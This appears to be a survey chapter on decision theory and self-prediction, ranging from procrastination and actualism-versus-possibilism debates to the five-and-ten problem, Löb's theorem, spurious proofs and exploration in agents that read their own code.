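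The averaging rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on how Paul counts his options. Suppose he distinguishes ten ways of refraining, such as walking away or sitting down. He is certain that he is not a psychopath if he does any of these, and certain that he is one if he presses, so his average credence over all eleven options is 1/11, or about 0.09. Pressing now scores about 0.9, so by this rule he should press. Dohrn would let him give more weight to the credence that makes pressing look dangerous, since underestimating the danger could kill him. If he uses a credence of 1 for every option, pressing scores −90 however he counts them. But then he refrains because of how cautiously he chose the fiction, and Dohrn deliberately leaves open whether rationality requires any particular degree of caution.

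## Accepting a task one will probably not finish

Jane, Clara and Paul each faced a single choice. Other choices commit an agent to acting later, so the agent also has to judge how it will behave then. The best-known example is Professor Procrastinate, from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

An editor invites a professor to review a colleague's book, which he understands better than anyone else. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though only his own later choices would stop him. That is the worst outcome, because nobody else will review the book in the meantime. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer. Should he accept?

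### The professor's odds of finishing

Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Let q be the professor's credence that he would write the review if he accepted.

accept: q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q
decline: 6

He should accept if q is above 0.6. If q is 0.1, accepting scores only 1, so he should decline. In general, the threshold is

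(value of declining − value of failing) / (value of finishing − value of failing)

It can be rational to start something one will probably abandon when the threshold is low. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* describes Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He knows that if he went in, he would probably walk straight out without confessing. If confessing is worth 100, staying outside 0, and walking in and out −1, the threshold is a 1/101 chance of confessing. Green should therefore go in even if he gives himself only a 2% chance.

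The professor may be wrong about q. Suppose he puts it at 0.8, but a habit he has never noticed makes it certain that he would not write. The ordinary calculation gives 8 for accepting, so he accepts. Given the habit, accepting is worth 0, so he should decline. Without discovering the habit, he could get this right only if his reply to the editor depended on it, for instance if the aversion to deadlines that would stop him writing also inclined him to decline.

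### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists take as given what the professor would do after accepting, and conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists consider only what he could do, and conclude that he ought to accept, because accepting and then writing is the best option open to him. The choice between these views is not easy. White cites Holly Goldman as defending actualism in 1976 and possibilism in 1978.

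Possibilists can object that actualism lets people escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. White quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who observes that someone told to save a drowning child cannot sensibly reply "but I'm not gonna". An actualist can answer that if the professor accepts the review, as the possibilist advises, his colleague's book will go unreviewed.

Actualism also seems to make contradictory demands. The professor ought to decline if the options are just accepting and declining. But accepting and writing is the best complete course of action, so he ought to do that too, and he cannot do both. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline because he would not write if he accepted, so if he did accept and write, he would not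 have been obliged to decline.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, notes that this reply works only if the professor's obligations depend on what he will in fact do. If they depend on what he believes he will do, the conflict remains, because even if writing the review would prove his belief wrong, he would still have held it when he answered the editor.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an option. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reports that Jackson and Pargetter separate how to evaluate options from which set of options to consider, and that they think the right set depends on exactly what one is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the debate as being about which acts are relevant options for the agent. If the professor's options are accepting and declining, he should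 decline. If "accept and write" is a single option that he can choose now, he should choose it.

Douglas Portmore takes a middle position in *What Are Our Options?*, limiting an agent's options at a time to the acts that are "scrupulously securable" by her at that time. According to White, Portmore's test is whether the agent's present intentions and other attitudes can ensure that she will do the act. Accepting the review and writing it is therefore an option for the professor if a firm resolution today would get it written next month, even if he isn't going to make that resolution. It is not an option if any resolution he made today would fade. Someone who cannot see how his intentions work may not know which of these cases he is in.

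### Acts that turn out not to be available

John, who hurt his back bending down for a $100 bill, was wrong to think that picking it up was one of his options at that moment. Isaacs and Levinstein see no principled way for decision theory to allow for his uncertainty about what he can do, because any act it recommends must be one he can do, however sure he is that he could do something else.

One could say instead that John's option was to try. Suppose he is 99% sure that his back will hold, and that three days in traction would be as bad for him as losing $5,000. Trying then has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = $49, so he should try, and his injury is bad luck. Isaacs and Levinstein anticipate this kind of reply. They say that whatever ordinary acts we list as options, an agent might be unsure whether it can perform them, even if the act is only pressing a button.

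Under self-confident decision theory, what John should do also depends on how we describe his options. Suppose that picking up the bill is one of his options only if his back is sound. Then his decision situation depends on his back. Conditional on his actual situation, he is certain that reaching for the bill would only injure him, so he should leave it. But if his only options are trying and walking on, they are the same whether or not his back is sound. His back is then part of the outside world, like the weather, and he should try to pick up the bill.

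An agent can also overlook an act it could perform, and Isaacs and Levinstein point out that this can affect its choice among the others. Suppose a diner thinks a restaurant serves only salad and fish, and orders the salad because he doubts the kitchen cooks fish well. The restaurant also serves oysters, which he would take as a sign that the fish was good. Given the options he really has, he should order the fish, even though he has never considered the oysters.

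### Options for an agent unsure of its abilities

Hedden sets three conditions for an account of options that suits such agents: an agent must be able to do whatever counts as an option for it, it must believe that it can, and agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Otherwise, he argues, a theory of what one ought to do would give poor guidance, imply that people are open to criticism for things they could not have known, and make bad predictions about rational agents.

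His example is a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 4, and being swept off her feet −20. She is able to ford the creek, but gives herself only a 50% chance. The proposition that she fords the creek entails that she gets across, so the expected utility of fording it is 10, which leaves out the danger. If the option is *deciding* to ford the creek, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and she should turn back.

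Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. He considers the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an agent can decide to do something unless it believes the decision would be ineffective. The professor believes that he would not carry out a decision to accept and write, so he cannot make it. He can decide to accept, leaving the writing open, or decide to decline. He ought to decide to decline, and has no conflicting obligation. He may still be irrational, either because he cannot control his future self or because he has no good evidence that he would procrastinate.

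Hedden grants that this account satisfies his second condition only to the extent that the agent knows its own mind. If the professor can't tell whether he believes he would procrastinate, he can't tell whether "decide to accept and write" is one of his options. An agent that doesn't know its credences may therefore not know its options, even when every option is a mental act.

The other difficulty comes from a case borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon watches an agent's brain and intervenes if the agent is about to make a certain decision. The agent then cannot make that decision, though its beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the demon. Hedden replies that no rational requirement applies to an agent under such interference. *Options must be external* (2020) argues instead that, for any decision an agent can make, a demon could be blocking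 someone else with exactly the same mental states from making it. So if options must be things one can do, and must also be the same for everyone in the same mental state, nobody ever has any options. The paper keeps the first requirement and gives up the second.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, agrees that options are something like decisions but doubts that agents can always describe them. His example, from Richard Jeffrey, is a marksman who adjusts his rifle for the wind. The marksman controls his joints so finely that he is choosing between thousands of positions. The description "decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them, and a list of the forces in each joint would mean nothing to him.

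Schwarz's solution resembles the way engineers build robots. Suppose a robot can send commands to its motors. Each command has a tag in the robot's probability function, and the tag does not describe the command or anything else. The robot learns what tends to follow each tag. It might give probability 0.8 to moving left, supposing it selects tag X, and lower this to 0.5 after learning that the floor is slippery. When it selects X, it becomes certain of X and sends the motor command, but it need not be certain that it will move. Schwarz thinks we should model all rational choice this way, with the tags as the options. In his sense, a decision is whatever internal state controls the agent's behaviour in line with its beliefs and desires, and the agent need not be aware of it.

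An agent of this kind can choose well among internal states it cannot inspect, because it only needs to know what usually follows each one. The professor can therefore account for his weakness of will as he would for a slippery floor, by assigning a low probability to writing the review if he selects the tag for accepting, even if he doesn't know why that probability is low.

Schwarz's model cannot handle every doubt about one's abilities. Suppose an agent suspects that a demon will strike if the agent is about to decide to turn left. This is a reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would strike before the agent made the decision, so conditional on having decided to turn left, the agent is certain that there was no demon. The danger therefore doesn't affect the calculation, just as it didn't when the hiker evaluated fording the creek. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may have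 to set such cases aside.

### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

The professor's calculation uses a credence about what he will do next month. Some philosophers deny that he can have a credence about the choice he is making now. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such a credence would play no useful role in deliberation, and Isaac Levi summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

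White illustrates this with someone deciding whether to get up. Suppose she thinks she will probably stay in bed and treats this as a reason to get up. If she decides to get up for that reason, she no longer thinks she will probably stay in bed, and the reason disappears. Her prediction also can't be a reason to stay in bed, because she regards the choice as hers and can make the prediction false by getting up.

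In Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the main argument is about betting odds. Suppose the professor's credence that he would write is 0.1, so that declining is worth 6 and accepting 1. While he is making up his mind, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if he declines. He now has four options:

| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the review | 6.1 | 6 |
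| Accepts the review | 0.1 | 1 |

The best option is to decline the review and buy the bet at any price below 1. If credences are the odds at which one is willing to bet, the professor is already certain that he will decline. But Levi holds that an agent can only choose between acts that it regards as serious possibilities. The professor would then have just one option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi therefore concludes that a deliberating agent should not assign credences to its options. His objection is that such credences could not help to determine expected utilities, not that they would be incoherent.

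Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do one of them on its own. The professor is willing to buy the bet *and* decline, but if he had any doubt that he would decline after paying, he might refuse the bet. Levi replies that the professor cannot have this doubt, because buying the bet and declining is by hypothesis something he can choose, and he must be certain that if he chooses it he will do it. If he lacks this control, he is not deliberating about whether to decline, and may predict whether he will as he would predict anyone else's behaviour.

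Levi's reply assumes that an agent is certain it will do what it chooses. Many of the agents in earlier sections lack this certainty, because they cannot tell what they have decided or may fail to carry it out. On Levi's view, they aren't deliberating about their acts at all, and much ordinary human choice wouldn't count as deliberation either.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek also reject the thesis. Joyce argued in 2002 that it rests on a mistaken account of how to measure belief. Bets on one's own acts are a poor measure because they can change the acts. If a bet paid the professor 20 for accepting the review, he would be willing to pay up to 15 for it, since 1 + 20 − 15 = 6, which is what declining is worth to him without the bet. He would pay up to 20 for a bet that paid 20 if he declined. Dividing each price by the payout gives 0.75 and 1, which cannot both be his credences, because they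 add up to more than 1. Levi could say this is because the professor has no credences about his choice, while Joyce takes it as a reason not to infer credences from such bets. Joyce also holds that beliefs about one's own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling, and that an agent needs them to reach a decision at all. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) argues that it can be rational to assign probabilities to one's options while choosing between them.

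Credences about one's own acts are also hard to remove without losing other credences. Ruth's credence in rain was 0.3 overall, 0.6 if she took her umbrella and 0.1 if she left it. Together, these imply a credence of 0.4 that she will take it. If she cannot have that credence while she is choosing, she must also lack at least one of the other three. Paul's case is similar. CDT evaluates pressing using his credence that he is a psychopath, which equals his credence that he will press. His prediction about pressing therefore bears on his choice as evidence of whether he is a psychopath, though it would not help him decide whether to get out of bed.

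### When self-prediction is legitimate

White accepts Spohn's argument but observes that it applies only to the choice one is making now. His main example is someone deciding whether to phone his mother on Mother's Day. A kind phone call would be best, but he knows from experience that he would probably say something cruel. An email would disappoint her less than a cruel call would. He can predict how he would behave on the phone because he is not deciding that now, and White thinks the son may be right to send the email.

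In a 2015 book, Berislav Marušić calls this kind of prediction "epistemic evasion". He argues that how the son speaks to his mother is up to the son, who should therefore decide to be kind instead of consulting the evidence about whether he will be. White replies that the son can admit that his choices will determine what he says, and that he will be to blame for them, while doubting that a resolution made now would last through the call. If the son can't settle the matter in advance, White says, that is a flaw he has to deal with.

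But White also thinks calculating expected value permits too much. Pierre's friend has trusted him with an embarrassing secret, and Pierre expects to give it away sooner or later. He reasons that he may as well reveal it now, when doing so will make him popular. The son who sends an email is trying to spare his mother's feelings, which is also why a kind call would be best. Pierre wants popularity, which he would have to give up if he were loyal, and he is using his own disloyalty as an excuse to pursue it.

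White turns this contrast into a rule about the best course (A), the second-best (B) and a failed attempt at A (C). Some reasons for preferring B to C are also reasons for preferring B to A, but the case for A would outweigh them if the agent could be relied on to carry out A. White says that the agent may not count these reasons in favour of B, and may choose B only if B's other advantages over C justify not attempting A.

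White's rule can change what the professor should do. Suppose that 2 of the 6 units he gets from declining come from having a month without a deadline, and the other 4 come from the book's getting a competent review. That month is better than the one he would have if he accepted, whether or not he wrote the review, so White's rule doesn't count the 2 units. This lowers the threshold for accepting from 0.6 to 0.4. If his credence that he would write the review is 0.5, accepting scores 5. He should then decline on the ordinary calculation, where declining scores 6, but accept under White's rule, where declining scores 4.

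White is less sure about Patty, a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps an almost full packet because she will probably relapse and cigarettes are expensive. Saving money does not conflict with quitting, so the rule allows her to keep the packet, but keeping it makes failure more likely. Expected value may be enough to explain the mistake. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her and throwing the packet away raises her chance of success by one percentage point, she gains an expected $100 by risking $10. White suspects that this is not the full explanation, and that someone committed to a difficult goal should put the best chance of success ahead of limiting the losses from failure.

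### Asking "what would I decide?" while deciding

An agent can ask what it would decide on some other occasion and answer from evidence, as the professor does about next month. If it asks about the choice in front of it, it can answer in two ways. It can consult its record, and learn perhaps that it usually declines. This gives it no reason to decline, except where declining is a sign of some further fact that matters. Or it can work out which act is best, but then it has simply deliberated, and the answer is its decision. (A program that tries to predict its own output by running its own code meets a stricter version of this problem.)

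"What would I decide if I knew how I work?" is a different question. It concerns a better-informed version of the agent, so neither Spohn's argument nor Levi's rules out having a credence about the answer. But the answer may be a bad guide for the actual agent. Suppose the professor could overcome his habit of putting things off if he knew about it. The informed professor would accept the invitation and write the review, for a payoff of 10. If the actual professor copies this decision, he will still have the habit, so he won't write the review and will get 0. Advice to him would have to allow for the habit.

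There may also be no settled fact about whether he would follow through. Suppose he would write the review with probability 0.7 if he were confident of writing it, because he would then plan his month around it, and with probability 0.1 if he were not. A credence of 0.7 would be accurate if he had it, and so would a credence of 0.1. Accepting scores 7 on the first credence, so he should accept, and 1 on the second, so he should decline. If he is a pessimist, conditioning on the truth about himself will only confirm that he should decline, even though he would have been just as accurate, and better off by 1, if he had been confident.

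## A program that reads its own code but cannot predict its output

The professor could be wrong about himself because he had never noticed one of his habits. A program that can read its whole decision procedure doesn't have that problem, but it may still be unable to predict what it will do. If it reasons about its own output in the wrong way, it can end up with the worse of two options.

### How a program can obtain its own code

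A programmer can't give a program its own text by pasting it in, because the pasted text would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. The logician Stephen Kleene solved this problem in 1938. His recursion theorem states that for any computable task that takes a program's text as input, some program performs that task on its own text.

The university course notes *CS208 Logic & Algorithms* explain that programs and data are the same kind of thing, so a program can take itself as an input. Let F be a task, such as counting the letters in a text or looking for proofs about what a program will output.

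1. For any program q, let double(q) be the program "run q with the text of q as its input".
2. Let g be the program "given the text of q, write out double(q) and do F to it".
3. The program we want is double(g), which is "run g with the text of g as its input".

When double(g) runs, g writes out double(g), which is the program that is running, and does F to it. The trick also works in English. Anyone who follows the instruction *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* will write out that same instruction.

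### Why the code is not enough

A program's text can be much smaller than a full model of the program at work. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent cannot model its world in every detail, they point out, because the model would have to include the agent in every detail. A little counting shows why. An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. A record of its exact state plus one more fact, such as whether it is raining, would have to distinguish 2ⁿ⁺¹ possibilities, and n bits cannot do that. (An infinite pattern such as a fractal can contain a perfect copy of itself, but a finite memory cannot.)

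A program also doesn't have time to predict its output by simulating its whole run. Suppose it takes a program two steps to simulate one step of any program. If it ran for N steps in total, including a full simulation of itself, the simulation alone would take 2N steps, which is impossible. So a program with the rule "simulate myself, then return the result" never returns anything.

Sometimes there is a short cut. If a program does a long calculation and then returns 5 whatever the answer is, anyone can see that it will return 5 without doing the calculation. But no short cut works for every program. Suppose somebody claims to have written a program, *predict*, that takes the text of any program that returns 5 or 10 and always reports correctly which it will return. By the recursion theorem, we can build another program, *contrary*, which does the following:

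1. Obtain its own text.
2. Run *predict* on that text.
3. Return 10 if the answer is 5, and 5 if the answer is 10.

Whatever *predict* reports about *contrary* is false, so *predict* does not do what its author claimed. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The forum post *Decision Theories* concludes that any program for deducing the outputs of other programs must sometimes fail, and should be written to answer "Unknown" when it does. The post adds that the same difficulty may arise without anyone building a contrary program, when two programs each try to deduce what the other will do.

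The argument leaves open whether a particular program can predict itself. Most programs aren't designed to do the opposite of what is predicted, and many are simple enough to predict. But knowing its own output in advance creates a separate problem for a program that is trying to choose well.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as it can. It can read its own code and the code of the world around it. It should take the $10.

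Suppose, however, that it has somehow worked out that it will take the $5. The credences it needs to evaluate taking the $10 under EDT are then undefined:

c(s | take $10) = c(s and take $10) / c(take $10) = 0/0

The conditioning rule has the same problem when K, the truth about the agent's own structure, is its complete code. Clara's desire for a cigarette did not settle whether she would smoke, but a deterministic program's code and input allow only one act, so c(s | a, K) is undefined for every other act a.

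The causal version of the rule, which uses c(a → s | K), avoids dividing by zero, but the agent must still judge what would happen if code returned something it mathematically cannot return. Most theories of "would" consider possible situations in which the agent acts differently. No such situation exists here, just as there is no possible situation in which 7 is even. Demski and Garrabrant call suppositions of this kind *counterlogicals*.

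### Slepnev's model

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, described a way for a program to make such comparisons, in the forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His model has two functions. The function agent() returns an act, and world() calls agent() and returns the resulting payoff. Both are deterministic, and agent() has access to the code of both. It chooses as follows:

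1. Search through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
2. Find the theorem with the largest u, and return the a that goes with it.

In Newcomb's problem, world() calls agent() twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to compute the payoff. The program can easily prove from the code of world() alone that taking only the opaque box implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that taking both boxes implies $1,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

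One of the two theorems has a false premise, because the program takes only one of the acts. In logic, "P implies Q" means only that P is false or Q is true, so a false premise implies anything. Even so, the program can find only one payoff for each act, which is the one that follows from the code of world(). Suppose it found two different payoffs for an act that it doesn't take. That act would then imply a contradiction, and therefore every payoff, including one larger than the program's actual payoff. The program would have found that theorem too and taken the act, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't.

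The program cannot derive a contradiction by going through this argument itself and concluding that it won't take both boxes. As a commenter on the post explains, the argument assumes that the program's axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The program can compare its options because it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent.

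The model works only if the search is exhaustive and the limit is long enough to include the straightforward proofs. A program that searches differently can take the $5.

### Löb's theorem

The mistake depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can prove things about programs, and about what PA itself can prove. Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to be able to prove □P → P for every P, since this only expresses confidence that what PA proves is true. Löb showed that PA can prove it only when it can prove P anyway:

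if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

When P is a contradiction, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, this amounts to Gödel's second theorem.

The proof uses self-reference much as Kleene's theorem does. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", and suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable.
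3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable.
4. By our supposition, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
5. But this is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, P follows.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives three conditions that a system must meet for this argument to work, besides having self-referential sentences. Anything that provably follows from something provable must itself be provable, anything provable must be provably provable, and for each of its theorems, the system must be able to prove that the theorem is provable. The paper argues that most formal models of knowledge and belief in philosophy, economics and computer science assume these conditions, and become inconsistent when applied to agents that can reason about themselves. It offers two weaker logics that avoid Löb's theorem.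 Such a logic would block the proof that follows, but would not by itself let an agent that already knew it would take the $5 work out what to expect from the $10.

### How a program proves that it should take $5

Demski and Garrabrant describe a seemingly cautious program, A, that spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if A takes $5 the payoff is x, and if A takes $10 the payoff is y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The payoff is the value of the bill it takes, so one would expect A never to find such a proof.

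Let P be the statement "if A takes $5 the payoff is 5, and if A takes $10 the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then A, which searches for long enough, finds a proof that $5 is better.
2. So A takes the $5.
3. The payoff is therefore 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used only the code of A and of the world, so PA can carry it out too.
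6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything A has proved is true. The statement "if A takes the $10, the payoff is 0" is true in the logician's sense of "if", because A doesn't take the $10. A's error is to treat that statement as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call A's proof a *spurious proof*, and they stress that further thought will not correct the error. A does better if its search is too short to find the proof, because then it takes the $10 by default.

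Since A has only limited time, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one for programs that read each other's code. Let k be the length of the longest proof that a program will consider, and let P[k] be a statement about that program. Suppose the system proves that, once k is large enough, P[k] is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k. Suppose also that the system can check its own proofs reasonably efficiently; the paper shows that a polynomial increase in length is good enough. Then P[k] has a proof of length at most k for all sufficiently large k, so a time limit protects A only if the limit is short.

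The same problem can arise with probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagines a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. The agent's source of probabilities assigns 99% to "act 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "act 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore chooses act 2, which makes both statements true. The source would pass a test that penalised it only for assigning high probability to false statements.

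### Which proof the program finds first

Under A's rule, finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. Suppose the program instead looks for any proofs about the payoffs of both acts, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first ones it finds. In the simple five-and-ten problem it will take the $10, because the straightforward proofs are very short.

But spurious proofs can be short too. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that runs a long, pointless calculation before paying out the $10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance.) The straightforward proof has to follow the whole calculation, but a spurious proof in favour of the $5 can ignore it, since in that proof the program never takes the $10. So a search that tries the shortest proofs first may find the spurious one. If the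 calculation ended in a payoff of $0 instead of $10, the same search could lead the program to correctly take the $5, but because of a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly what such programs do in a simplified setting. The program can ask an imaginary device, a halting oracle, whether PA proves any given statement. For each act, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff, and breaks ties in favour of the act that comes later in its list. Benson-Tilsen proved that its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tries first for each act. If the program lists the $5 before the $10, the theorem gives these results:

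| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The program takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

In the first row, suppose PA proves that the program won't take the $10. Then PA also proves "if it takes the $10, the payoff is 0", so the program records 0 for the $10 and takes the $5. PA can therefore prove that if PA proves the program won't take the $10, the program won't take it. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves the program won't take the $10. In the third row, the program makes the best choice, but through the same kind of argument, after proving that it won't take the $5.

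The fourth row suggests that trying the best payoffs first could fix the problem. Benson-Tilsen showed that when the program knows which payoffs are possible but not which act yields which, the only search order certain to find the best act starts, for every act, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. The result assumes that PA can prove each act's payoff, which isn't always true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* considers a world in which act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 always yields 5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 implies a payoff of 10, and act 2 otherwise.

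If PA proved this, it would also prove its own consistency, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the agent would take act 1 and get 0. So, assuming PA is consistent, it does not prove this, and the agent takes act 2 and gets 5. By a similar argument, PA proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0. Intuitively this is wrong, because PA is consistent and act 1 would have paid 10.

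This example also counts against a test that calls an implication spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to prove its premise false. The test does not flag the misleading implication here, because PA cannot prove its premise false. Proving that the agent won't take act 1 would again amount to proving that PA is consistent. Slepnev also objected that he could make such tests fail by altering the formal system so that some proofs became longer.

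### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov, who developed these models with Slepnev, proposed a more direct repair. Slepnev presents it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent follows these steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each act such that the system proves "taking this act implies this payoff".
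3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the system proved that taking the $10 implies a payoff of 0. The system also proves, from the code of the world, that taking the $10 implies a payoff of 10. It can then prove that the agent does not take the $10. But the first step would then make the agent take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes the $10 without triggering the first step.

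The agent is similar to *contrary* and makes use of the diagonal argument. If it found a proof that it won't take some action, it would take that action, so no such proof exists in its own system. Someone with stronger axioms can still prove that it will take the $10.

The repair requires a halting oracle, which no real computer has, and the agent has no answer when it can't prove a payoff for one of its acts. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the first step. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The natural version is to take any act with probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitely small value. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless regards the theorem about search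 orders as some evidence that an agent which knows all the consequences of its beliefs may have no better way to protect itself.

*Decision Theories* argues that forbidding the program to reason about its own output won't work. The program can still do so indirectly, through statements about numbers that happen to encode its own code, and no program can recognise every such encoding.

A more promising idea is to cut the agent out of the world, replace it with a blank, and calculate what would happen for each act that might fill the blank. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right payoffs in the simple problems. But somebody has to specify where the blanks go. If the world contains a second program that works differently but always returns the same act, filling in only the first blank misses the connection between them, whereas Slepnev's agent can discover it by proof. Demski and Garrabrant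 think the five-and-ten problem looks so easy to us because we describe it from outside and have already separated the agent from everything else.

### Uncertainty about one's own code

All of this assumes that the program is certain of its code. A critic may object that no agent inside the world could be certain of that. An agent can read a file that purports to be its code, but it has only empirical evidence that the hardware is running that file, or that the hardware works like a computer at all. If the agent is never certain which code it is running, it is never certain that it won't take the $10, so it has a reason to keep looking until it finds out that the $10 is worth 10.

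Whether this helps depends on how the agent uses its uncertainty. Suppose it is 95% sure that it is running a certain piece of code, for which it has a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays 0. In the other 5% of cases, it expects the $10 to pay 10. If it averages these, it values taking the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the usual problem can arise in this way within the 95%. If the agent follows EDT, however, it reasons that taking the $10 would show that it was running some other code. It then counts only the 5% of cases, values the $10 at 10, and correctly takes it.

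Even an evidentialist can go wrong if taking an action would be evidence of something bad about the agent. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but an agent with damaged circuits will lose 100. The chance of damage is one in a million, and a damaged agent always goes right. Conditional on going right, the agent is certain that it is damaged. Going right therefore scores −100, so an undamaged agent always goes left.

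One remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally. Suppose it also goes right at random once in a thousand trips. Its credence that it is damaged, given that it goes right, falls to about 0.001, and going right scores about 9.9, so it now prefers the right path. Computer scientists call this epsilon-exploration, after the small probability ε of acting at random. It works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different act whenever it is too sure what it will do, a rule close to playing chicken.

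Exploration sometimes leads to bad acts, but the more serious problem is that the agent learns from it what happens when it does something *unexpectedly*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, but the agent would not be hired if it had a settled policy of stealing.

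In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns by occasionally exploring can end up taking both boxes and getting less money. Suppose it normally takes only the opaque box, and the predictor responds to its normal behaviour. On the rare occasions when it explores by taking both, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it learns to take both. The opaque box is then empty. Taking both now brings $1,000, while exploring by taking only the opaque box brings nothing, so the agent has no reason to change back. When a commenter suggested adding a little randomness to the proof-searching agent, Slepnev replied that all copies of the agent would have to be random in the same way at the same time, which is often unrealistic.

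The philosopher Schwarz raises the question of certainty differently in his discussion of functional decision theory, which evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's decision algorithm returns it. In the theory as presented, this supposition is mathematically false for every act but one, and there is no explanation of how to work out what would follow from it. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the $10, which is possible because such agents exist. But the agent could then no longer hold fixed that it follows the decision theory it does.

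This seems to be the most natural reading of "what if I took the $10?", though it leaves open what else to hold fixed, since an agent of a different kind might have different copies, a different history or damaged circuits. Demski and Garrabrant think the example exposes a gap in our understanding of what it means for an act to have consequences. They would agree that the puzzle is not mainly about certainty, and they aren't worried that intelligent machines will get stuck because they know what they are about to do. People may have absurd ideas about acts they know they won't perform, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still take the $10.

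### Agents that learn to predict themselves

More recent work often uses prediction instead of proofs. Much of it starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so the environments it considers can't contain AIXI itself. One possible fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, focus on a variant of this kind and aim to prove that AIXI's alleged failures really occur.

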